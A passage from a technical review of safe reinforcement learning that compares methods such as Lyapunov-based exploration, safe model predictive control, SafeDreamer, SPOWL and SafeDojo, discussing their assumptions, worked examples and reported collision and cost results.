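Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use this kind of bound to find a region that the system never leaves. Their method needs a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else. Energy is a good candidate for a mechanical system. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state with v ≤ c, the system stays in the region v ≤ c and eventually reaches the goal. This condition is stricter than that of a barrier certificate, which doesn't require progress towards a goal.

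With a learned model, the next value of v is uncertain. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, the next value is at most v(μ) + L_vβσ. The algorithm checks this upper limit on a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point x in the region it requires

v(μ) + L_vβσ < v(x) − Lτ, with L = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

where L_f and L_π limit how fast the dynamics and the policy can change. The term Lτ covers the states between grid points.

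Suppose v is 1 now and the model predicts 0.90 for the next step, with σ = 0.01, β = 5 and all the rate limits equal to 1. The next value is at most 0.95. With τ = 0.01, Lτ is 0.03, so the next value must be below 0.97, and the state passes. If σ were 0.02, the upper limit would be 1.00 and the state would fail.

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It looks for the policy with the largest region in which every grid point passes.
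2. It takes measurements inside this region where they are most informative, using only actions that provably keep the system inside.
3. It refits the model. The standard deviations fall, more states pass, and the region can grow.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every region certified this way lies inside the true one. They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum with a neural-network policy, and the pendulum never fell during learning. To enforce a separate state constraint, the designer would also have to keep c small enough that the region lies inside the safe set.

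As with barriers, checking states on a grid limits the method to small systems. The test also always fails right next to the goal, where v is smaller than Lτ, so this area has to be handled separately, for example by keeping the initial policy there.

### Planning a way back

Koller and colleagues avoid the grid by checking only the states the system is about to visit. At each step, their planner looks for two trajectories with the same first action. The performance trajectory is optimised for the task, using approximate predictions. The safety trajectory must satisfy the constraints for all the dynamics the confidence bound allows, and it must end in a region from which a known backup controller can keep the system within its limits forever.

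After the first action, the rest of the safety trajectory is still a valid way back. If the planner finds nothing better at the next step, it can follow the rest of that trajectory and then hand over to the backup controller. Model predictive shielding uses the same argument, but it assumes that the model it uses to simulate the backup controller is exact.

The safety trajectory is a sequence of ellipsoids, each of which must contain every state the system could reach from anywhere in the previous one. The original version of the method, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018), already dropped the assumption that the model's errors are independent, so it avoids PILCO's mistake of treating a fixed unknown as new noise at every step.

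Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 12.5 metres to stop. If the model only places the braking rate between 3.5 and 4.5, the planner has to allow 14.3 metres. Once data from gentler braking have narrowed the range to between 3.9 and 4.1, the planner has to allow only 12.8 metres.

Koller and colleagues used the method to safely explore the dynamics of a simulated pendulum and to learn a task on a cart-pole system. The safety trajectory was important for avoiding crashes, and the performance trajectory was important for solving the task. Polymenakos and colleagues point out that the bounds need constants that are very difficult to compute in practice.

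### Exploring within a cost budget

ActSafe, a 2025 algorithm that Vignola and colleagues use as a baseline, applies the confidence bound to a cost budget. It first runs policies that visit states where the model is uncertain, but only if each policy's pessimistic cost estimate is within the budget. It then maximises reward. The theory guarantees that the final policy is nearly optimal, but the agent may earn little reward while it explores.

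The pessimistic estimate is the highest expected cost under any dynamics that the confidence bound allows. Finding this worst case is generally intractable. Vignola and colleagues say that ActSafe and similar methods therefore approximate it with heuristics and lose the original guarantees.

Their own algorithm, SBSRL, avoids the worst case by testing policies in M sampled models. Its guarantee needs one sample within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

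M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − exp(−m(½B² + φ(ζ))))

Here φ(ζ) measures how rarely a random function from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of zero. With m = 4, B = 2 and δ = 5%, M would have to be about 8,900 even if φ were zero, and about 4 trillion if φ were 5.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples. In their main tests, they also drew new noise at every step instead of following one sampled function through the whole trajectory, a shortcut the theorem doesn't cover. In a comparison on a pendulum and a cart-pole, neither the shortcut nor the theorem's method led to any violations in five runs per task. A third method, which drew new functions after each episode, slightly exceeded the budget on the cart-pole.

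The theorem also requires a policy that meets the reduced budget in every sample. In the experiments, the planner instead subtracted fixed penalties for exceeding it. Vignola and colleagues note that adjusting the weights during planning could enforce the constraint more tightly but would require more computation.

The constraint in these tests was weaker than a ban on certain states. In the pendulum test, it limited the sum of the pendulum's angular speeds over all the steps in an episode, so it did not forbid any single speed.

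They also ran a neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car, making 60 decisions a second and starting from a policy trained on recorded driving. In three runs, it earned more reward than this initial policy and stayed within its cost limit throughout, while a version that applied the constraint only to the average estimate had higher costs. Vignola and colleagues call the neural-network version a heuristic that the theorems don't cover.

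### Known dynamics with a learned backup

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) proves a guarantee with no failure probability, but only for known, deterministic dynamics. The designer supplies equations of motion in which the action enters linearly. A simple controller holds the system in a small region around an equilibrium, and the method certifies that region mathematically.

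The algorithm, PS2-RL, then works in two phases. It first trains a backup policy to reach the small region quickly without violating the constraints. This policy doesn't need a certificate of its own, because the algorithm simulates it at every step to check whether it can return the system to the region in time. In the second phase, a layer at the end of the task policy replaces each action with the nearest one that still lets the backup policy return the system to the region. As in the method of Emam and colleagues, the algorithm computes gradients through this layer. The theorem covers any task policy, even an untrained one, if the system starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover.

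Yun and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. A vehicle with three state variables had to stay in its lane, and a quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a loop under a ceiling. In both tasks, they deliberately chose a target path that left the safe set. They compared PS2-RL with two fixed penalties and a Lagrange multiplier, among other methods, using ten training runs each and 1,000 test episodes per run. The table shows the error in sideways position for the vehicle and in overall position for the quadrotor.

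| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Fixed penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

Some error is unavoidable here. A vehicle that followed the path perfectly but stopped at the edge of the lane would still have an error of about 0.35 metres.

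The large fixed penalty was much safer than the adaptive weight on both tasks, and it was also more accurate on the quadrotor. But the adaptive weight could never fall, because its cost limit was zero. The two fixed penalties differed by a factor of 1,000, so a value in between might have kept the vehicle safe with a smaller error. PS2-RL also used the exact dynamics, an advantage the penalty methods lacked.

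Most of the safety came from the layer, since no episode was safe when Yun and colleagues removed it from the trained quadrotor policy. When they added it only after training, every episode was safe but the errors were 41% to 45% larger. Replacing the learned backup with a hand-designed one raised the vehicle's error from 0.53 to 0.97 metres.

The simulator used the same equations as the safety layer, so these results test the method and its implementation but not the assumption that the equations are right. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and tests on hardware to future work.

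### The assumptions side by side

The table compares these methods with five from earlier sections. For methods with a theorem, the columns describe what the theorem assumes and what it bounds. The experiments may use a different version of the method from the one the theorem covers.

| Method | Assumption about the model | Starting knowledge | What is bounded | State variables in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
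| SMBPO (fixed penalty) | Predicted set always contains the next state | Forbidden states, time to failure | Safety of each chosen action | Robots up to a humanoid |
| CAP (model-error margin) | Known limit on the error of every transition | Cost budget | Expected cost in every episode | Grid with 64 states, plus larger tasks |
| CRABS (learned certificate) | Predicted set always contains the next state | Forbidden states, safe policy | Whole trajectory, if the certificate is valid | 2 to 4 |
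| RL-CBF (barrier filter) | Error within k standard deviations | Rough model, valid barrier | Distance outside the safe region | 2 to 10 |
| SafePen (policy check) | Gaussian prediction is right at each step | Forbidden states, initial data | Predicted risk of each policy | 4 to 8 |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Calibrated, with limited rates of change | Lyapunov function, policy that is stable near the goal | All states, forever | 2 |
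| Koller and colleagues | Calibrated, with limited rates of change | Backup controller and its safe region | All states, forever | 2 and 4 |
| ActSafe | Calibrated | Safe policies | Expected cost in every episode | 2 and 4 in the comparison above |
| Vignola and colleagues | Norm of at most B, Gaussian noise | Policy that is safe under all prior dynamics | Expected cost in every episode | 2 and 4, plus the race car |
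| Yun and colleagues | Exact | Equations of motion | All states, forever | 3 and 10 |

Every method whose guarantee covers a whole trajectory on the real system needs a safe policy, a backup controller, a valid barrier or the equations to construct one. CAP and SMBPO need none of these, but there may be no policy or action that meets their conditions.

### When an assumption fails

Calibration matters most in states the agent hasn't visited, where it is hardest to test. Suppose the nearest recorded state is one unit away, the measurement there was almost free of noise, and the kernel's maximum is 1. The predicted standard deviation is then 0.80 with a length scale of 1, but only 0.32 with a length scale of 3. A model fitted to slow driving may end up with the longer scale because the car behaves regularly at low speeds. Its predicted range is then too narrow at the speed where the tyres begin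 to slip, and a pessimistic check will pass unsafe actions.

The designer can test for this by fitting the model to the slower runs and checking its predictions on the faster ones. If the true states fall outside the predicted ranges, the model is not calibrated. If they fall inside, the model has extrapolated correctly to speeds the car has already reached, which is only indirect evidence about higher speeds.

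The constant B has a similar problem. If it is too small, so is β, and the stated probability is wrong. Data can show that B is too small but not that it is large enough, because the function may change faster between or beyond the measurements. For example, measurements that rise from 0 to 1 within a tenth of a length scale rule out any B below 10, but a larger B could still be too small. The same is true of limits on rates of change such as L_f. A very large B is safer but makes the method more cautious. The theorem also takes the kernel as given, while researchers usually fit its length scales to the data.

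A safe starting policy is easier to check, because the designer can study that single policy before learning begins. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing it with the prior model, since most models are accurate near the equilibrium. If the policy is unsafe, the first episode may end in a violation. Runs on the real system can reveal an unsafe policy, but ruling out a small risk takes many runs.

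The starting policy also limits what the agent can learn. The optimality theorem of Vignola and colleagues covers only policies that the agent can reach from a safe starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones. At the junction, the first car can safely wait for the second or cross before it. If we gradually change one policy into the other, some policy in between puts both cars on the crossing together. An agent that starts by waiting may therefore never learn to go first, even if going first gives a higher reward.

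If SMBPO assumes too short a time to failure, its penalty may be too small and its rollouts may miss violations. This error usually shows up in real data only when a violation takes longer than assumed. Koller et al. and Yun et al. avoid the assumption by requiring the system to return to a region where it can stay safe. If their horizon is too short, their methods reject some recoverable states but don't accept irrecoverable ones.

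The effect of optimisation errors depends on the type of guarantee. SMBPO's theorem covers only the policy that maximises the penalised value, so a policy that falls short of the maximum may be unsafe. In most of the other methods, any policy that satisfies the tightened constraint is safe, and a poor optimiser only loses reward. The algorithm can recheck the constraint in the model before each run, so optimisation errors are the easiest kind to catch. CRABS is an exception, because its search for states that break the certificate may miss some.

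All these theorems also assume that the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the car's brakes wear, so that its maximum deceleration falls from 4 to 3.5 metres per second squared, after the model has narrowed it to between 3.9 and 4.1. The planner still starts braking 12.8 metres from the wall, and the car hits it at about 3.2 metres per second. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because a Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate shrinks with every measurement, even if the old ones no longer apply.

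Ordinary driving can reveal this change in the brakes, since every gentle stop measures them. The algorithms of Berkenkamp and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues also keep only the dynamics consistent with all the confidence ranges so far. If the ranges stop overlapping, at least one assumption has failed and the agent should return to its backup policy, although that policy may also depend on the brakes.

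### What a conditional guarantee is good for

One could object that a theorem with so many untested assumptions gives little assurance about a real robot. Yun et al. and Vignola et al. both reply that formal guarantees generally require some prior knowledge of the dynamics. Defenders can add that a conditional guarantee shows what to test. If the car's safety follows from the strength of its brakes, for example, the designer can measure the brakes on an empty road instead of testing the policy by driving the car at the wall many times.

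This reply is strongest when the program on the robot matches the theorem and the designer can test the assumptions without risking a violation. Designers can often test brake strength and the starting policy safely, but not B or the calibration at untried speeds. The program doesn't match the theorem if it uses 30 samples instead of thousands, or a tuned margin instead of the one in the proof. Confirming the assumptions is then not enough to establish safety, and the designer has to rely on tests of the system itself.

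## Results with camera images and large learned models

The guarantees described so far assume that the agent can measure the state. A robot with a camera receives only images, which may not show everything that matters. At the junction, an agent that knows both cars' positions can easily calculate whether both are within 10 metres of the crossing. An agent with only a dashboard camera has to infer those positions from pixels, and a parked van may hide the second car.

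### A learned state and a learned cost

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Most camera-based agents learn a compressed state z instead of predicting all of these numbers at every step. One network, the encoder, computes z from the latest image and a memory of earlier ones. A second network predicts the next z from the current z and the action, so rollouts can run entirely in the compressed state. Researchers usually call such a learned model a world model.

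The constraint has to be learned too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict the probability that a step incurs a cost, using real steps that the environment has labelled as safe or unsafe. The designer no longer has to describe the forbidden set, but she needs something that detects violations, such as a contact sensor.

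This removes the basis of most formal guarantees, for several reasons:

- Nobody can say which values of z are forbidden. A barrier certificate has to be negative on every forbidden state, but the numbers in z have no fixed physical meaning, and they change whenever training updates the encoder.
- Two different situations can produce the same z. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey from October 2026, points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable needed to choose a safe action. If z doesn't record whether there is a car behind the van, no function of z can separate the safe case from the unsafe one.
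- There is no true value of z to compare predictions with, because the encoder produces the target as well. An encoder that output zero for every image would make z perfectly predictable. Training avoids this extreme by also requiring z to predict rewards or images, but a small error in z still puts no limit on the error in the distance to an obstacle.
- The compressed state is far too large to check on a grid. In one of the systems below, part of it consists of 48 variables with 48 possible values each, which gives about 10⁸⁰ combinations.

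One could still prove that a policy's predicted cost stays within a budget, but the proof would apply only to the learned model, and there is no known limit on how far the real robot can depart from that model.

### What a budget of 25 permits

Most of the evidence comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, and its maintained successor, Safety-Gymnasium. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes the tasks, in which a robot has to reach a series of goals, push a box to them or press the right buttons. The robot incurs costs for entering hazardous areas, touching fragile vases or touching moving obstacles called gremlins. Task names combine the robot, the task and the difficulty, so PointGoal1 is the easier goal task for the simple Point robot.

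An episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, and the standard cost budget is 25 per episode. If each violating step adds 1 to the cost, this budget allows the robot to spend an average of 2.5% of its time in forbidden states.

The standard cost budget is not much stricter than having no constraint on some tasks. In Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, an agent that ignored costs had an average cost of 52 per episode on PointGoal1 and 34 on PointPush1. To meet the budget, it would have to cut its violations by about half on the first task and a quarter on the second.

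Huang and colleagues note that the robot starts each episode in a safe place and can avoid all costs by standing still, so the costs below mean little without the rewards.

### LAMBDA and Safe SLAC

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) introduced LAMBDA, which learns a probability distribution over the parameters of its model. It samples several models from this distribution, simulates the policy in each, and uses the highest predicted reward and the highest predicted cost. Suppose five models predict rewards of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 and costs of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. LAMBDA then uses a reward of 12 and a cost of 30, even if these come from different models. The optimistic reward estimate encourages exploration, and the pessimistic cost estimate leaves a margin for model error. LAMBDA enforces the cost budget with an augmented Lagrangian.

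The pessimistic estimate relies on the true model being among those sampled. If the true model is instead another random draw from the same distribution, for a policy chosen in advance it has a one in six chance of giving a higher cost than all five samples, which would make the estimate too low. The chance is higher for policies that the optimiser selected because they looked safe in those samples.

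LAMBDA learned from images on six Safety Gym tasks, with five seeds each. By the end of training, its average cost was at most 25 on all six. Its costs during training were similar to those of the comparison methods. The paper leaves safety during learning as an open question.

Hogewind and colleagues tested a simpler method, Safe SLAC, on the same six tasks with three seeds. It uses the learned model to infer the compressed state but doesn't train on rollouts. They first tried to set the Lagrange multiplier from the predicted long-term cost, but the predictions were too biased for the agent to learn safe policies, so they had to use the real cost of each training episode instead. The agent begins with 60,000 steps of random actions.

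Safe SLAC kept its average cost within the budget on every task except DoggoGoal1, where its four-legged robot slightly exceeded it. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made the robot much safer but reduced its reward. Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA on several tasks. Hogewind and colleagues attribute this to LAMBDA's pessimism, which leaves part of the budget unused.

Both methods made little progress on PointPush1, where the box blocks the camera while the robot pushes it. Agents with distance sensors did much better there. A better constraint method cannot supply the visual information that the box blocks.

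*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Sukhija and Krause, 2024), which shares two authors with LAMBDA, returns to the problem of constraint violations during training. Its method combines pessimism about model error with a log barrier and aims to keep every policy safe during learning. The paper reports an improvement in safety over the previous state of the art.

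### SafeDreamer

Huang and colleagues set a budget of 2 instead of 25. They built three versions of SafeDreamer on DreamerV3, a widely used camera-based agent.

The first version plans 15 steps ahead with constrained cross-entropy planning, as CAP does. To decide whether a plan is safe, it multiplies the plan's average predicted cost per step by the length of an episode. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the total predicted cost of a 15-step plan must therefore be below 0.03. A safe plan fails if the cost predictor wrongly outputs a 0.2% chance of a violation at every step. Huang and colleagues did not use a budget of zero because the predictor outputs small positive numbers even in completely safe states, so every plan would have failed.

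The second version adds a network that predicts costs beyond the 15 steps, and uses a PID controller to set a weight based on real episode costs. The third runs faster because it replaces planning with a policy, which is trained on 15-step rollouts using an augmented Lagrangian. It adjusts its multiplier using predicted costs instead of real ones.

The SafeDreamer paper tested the versions of its method on five image-based tasks, with five runs each. After two million training steps, the third version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of unconstrained DreamerV3 at nearly zero cost. The comparison with LAMBDA doesn't isolate the constraint method, because LAMBDA uses the first version of Dreamer, a weaker model, and its developers designed and tested it for a cost budget of 25.

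The length of the plan matters even when there is no model error. Huang and colleagues gave a planner the exact simulator but no estimate of costs after the 15th step, and it still had trouble staying safe on PointButton1, where the obstacles move. The planner could enter an irrecoverable state more than 15 steps before the collision.

SafeDreamer also did well on harder visual tasks:

| Task | Average cost, SafeDreamer | Average cost, DreamerV3 | Reward, SafeDreamer | Reward, DreamerV3 |
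|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing (cost for skidding) | 0.04 | 580 | 763 | 775 |
| FormulaOne (cost for hitting barriers) | 0.43 | 56 | 25.3 | 32.2 |

An average cost of 0.04 means that at most 4% of episodes contained a skid, whereas nearly half of CAP's training episodes on a similar task did. By the same reasoning, up to 43% of FormulaOne episodes could have contained a collision, so "nearly zero cost" can still mean frequent violations. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the car reached its destination in all ten tests but had an average cost of 2.2 for collisions and leaving the road.

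These figures come from test episodes after training. Huang and colleagues say that SafeDreamer behaves safely from the start of training. However, it first collects data with a random policy, and later measurements showed substantial costs during training.

### SPOWL

Those measurements come from Latyshev and colleagues, who compared SafeDreamer with their own algorithm, SPOWL. They argue that no fixed cost threshold suits a planner throughout training. Early on, the policy is still unsafe, so every plan has a high predicted long-term cost and a strict threshold blocks exploration. A loose threshold allows far more violations. Limiting the cost over only the next few steps doesn't solve this, because a limit of 1 per three-step plan still allows about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

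SPOWL uses its current policy as the standard instead. At each decision, it does the following:

1. It simulates action sequences from the policy for three steps and adds estimates of the reward and cost after that.
2. It searches for other sequences with at least the policy's average predicted reward and at most its average predicted cost.
3. It compares the first action of the resulting plan with the policy's action. It uses the planned action only if the predicted reward is no lower and the predicted cost no higher.

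The policy is trained with an augmented Lagrangian and a strict limit, but the planner's test only compares a plan's predicted cost with the policy's. If the policy's predicted cost is 10, a plan with a predicted cost of 9 passes, so the test cannot make an unsafe policy safe early in training.

The table shows results after five million steps. The training cost is the average per 1,000 steps, or about one episode.

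| Task | SPOWL: reward | SPOWL: final cost | SPOWL: training cost | SafeDreamer: reward | SafeDreamer: final cost | SafeDreamer: training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 28.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 22.1 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 26.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 0 | 12.7 |
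| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 28.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 26.0 |

On PointGoal1, SPOWL's cost during training averaged 13.3 per 1,000 steps, nearly nine times its final cost, and totalled about 66,500. The average was still well below the standard budget of 25. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations early in training are SPOWL's most notable limitation.

SPOWL earned more reward than SafeDreamer on every task, though SafeDreamer often had a lower final cost because it did very little. But these tests used distance and motion sensors rather than images, which SPOWL cannot yet process. SafeDreamer did much better in Huang and colleagues' image-based tests, so the table is weak evidence about performance with camera images. Latyshev and colleagues report the spread between runs but not the number of seeds.

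The two papers also differ on whether the model should learn to reconstruct what the robot observes. SafeDreamer's costs failed to fall when Huang and colleagues removed image reconstruction, but when Latyshev and colleagues added reconstruction to SPOWL, safety did not improve and reward dropped. The inputs may explain the difference. Distance sensors measure nearby obstacles directly, but in an image a small hazard may be only a few pixels, and a model trained mainly to predict reward can discard them.

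### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same approach to a much larger system. Its policy is a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot arm movements. The learned model is a video generator with 14 billion parameters. The arm must complete its tasks without touching an obstacle.

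The policy trains entirely inside the video generator, as follows:

1. From one starting image and instruction, the policy generates 16 trajectories, eight actions at a time. The video generator predicts the resulting images.
2. One network scores each image for success. A much smaller one predicts the probability of contact at each step from the compressed state and the proposed actions.
3. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
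4. The algorithm rescales the rewards and the costs within the group of 16 to have mean zero and standard deviation one. It then subtracts η times the rescaled cost from the rescaled reward, and makes the actions in high-scoring trajectories more likely.
5. It raises η if the group's average cost is above 0.2 and lowers it otherwise.

The limit of 0.2 allows some contact. A trajectory with three steps of certain contact and no risk elsewhere has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit. If all 16 trajectories are equally unsafe, the rescaling sets all their costs to zero, so raising η has no effect.

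The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The per-task rates suggest 50 test episodes on each of 16 tasks. A safe success is a task completed without a collision. The last column shows the average of the per-task rates.

| Method | Task success | Safe success | Episodes without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| The same, with a barrier-based action filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |
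| SafeVLA (cost budget, no learned model) | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| WMPO (learned model, no constraint) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

SafeDojo's main result is a safe success rate 8.25 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. Most of this gain came from completing more tasks, since its collision rate, 27% of episodes, was only 1.5 points lower. The action filter prevented more collisions but also kept many tasks from being completed. With obstacles in new positions, SafeDojo's safe success rate was 49.6% and SafeVLA's was 49.5%, a difference of one episode in 800. SafeVLA collided slightly less often in this test.

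An ablation on one task compared a fixed weight η with an adaptive one, both starting at 0.3. The adaptive weight gave 48% safe success and the fixed one 46%, a difference of one episode, while the fixed weight completed more tasks (68% against 60%). The starting value mattered far more. With an adaptive weight, safe success was 38% when η started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and the rule can lower η by at most 0.01 per update, so a poor starting value persists. The main results use 0.2, the best value on this task. The paper doesn't give the number of training runs.

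Training caused no collisions on a real robot. The learned model and the contact predictor used 750 recorded collisions for each group of four tasks, all from a conventional simulator. By comparison, one SafeVLA policy went through 4,282 unsafe trajectories during training. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, also use a learned simulator, where crashes are harmless, for an image-based racing game. A person drives in the simulator and then judges clips of the driving, from which the agent learns a reward. They warn that an agent can still violate a safety requirement after deployment if the learned reward doesn't capture it.

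### Few violations to learn from, and long rollouts

A learned cost predictor needs examples of violations, and a safe agent produces few. An agent with an average cost of 2 per episode is in a forbidden state in 0.2% of steps. SafeDreamer trains on batches of 1,024 steps, so a batch of this agent's data would contain about two unsafe steps. A predictor that always output "safe" would be right 99.8% of the time. Latyshev and colleagues found that this imbalance slowed cost learning even on PointGoal1, where the robot's motion is easy to learn.

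The data can also become less informative as the policy improves. Safe SLAC stores the most recent 200,000 steps. If it discards the oldest first, then over a long period without violations it loses the examples from which the agent learned to avoid them.

Giving unsafe steps more weight in training reduced costs faster in SafeDreamer, but it also inflates the predicted probability of a violation. If the true risk is 1% and unsafe examples count ten times as much, the best-fitting prediction is about 9%. This makes the agent more cautious, but the predicted cost can no longer be compared directly with a budget. Training on equal numbers of collision and collision-free trajectories, as SafeDojo does, may have a similar effect.

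On held-out data, SafeDojo's contact predictor gave a randomly chosen contact step a higher probability than a randomly chosen safe step 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. This doesn't show that the probabilities themselves are accurate, which matters for the limit of 0.2.

Long rollouts add further errors. SafeDojo's rollouts last up to 240 steps on most tasks and 512 on the longest, and the model predicts images in groups of eight, starting each group from the previous one. Training occasionally freezes the input images to make the video generator more tolerant of its own errors. Even so, safe success on the test task fell from 48% to 36% when the contact predictor relied only on images predicted for the coming actions. SafeDojo lists accumulated error over long rollouts as a limitation.

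The survey *Towards Safe World Models* argues that accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety. A realistic video can hide a physical error, and the error matters only if it changes which action the agent chooses. In the survey's example, the model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay leaves the robot too little time to stop. To find the cause of such a collision, researchers have to test the compressed state, the prediction, the planner and the controller separately. The survey finds that existing evidence often does not show which of these stages caused a failure.

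### Tests on physical robots

LAMBDA, Safe SLAC, SafeDreamer and SPOWL were tested only in simulation. SafeDojo also ran on real Franka robot arms, with a box placed in the arm's path. Its five tasks included putting bread in a toaster and stacking blocks with two arms, and each task had ten trials. To adapt to the real arms, the system used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

| Method | Completed tasks, of 50 | Completed without touching the box |
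|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 10 | 5 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 |
| WoVR (learned model, no constraint) | 33 | 11 |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 |

The comparison with WoVR is the clearest evidence that the constraint carried over from the learned model to the real arm. WoVR touched the box in two-thirds of the tasks it completed, while SafeDojo did so in 3 of 38. SafeDojo's overall collision rate could be anywhere from 6% to 30%, because the results don't show how often the arm touched the box in the 12 trials where it failed the task. All the trials also used the same kind of obstacle.

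Other physical tests avoid part of the problem. Ma, Chen and colleagues tested their generalised barrier on a real car, but the traffic was virtual, so the car didn't have to detect it with a camera.

SafeDojo uses its contact predictor only during training, so nothing checks the arm's actions at run time. Shielding with a learned model could add such a check, but each check would have to finish between decisions, and SafeDojo needed 32 data-centre GPUs to run the video generator and the policy during policy training. The paper recommends adding run-time monitoring and human oversight before real-world use.
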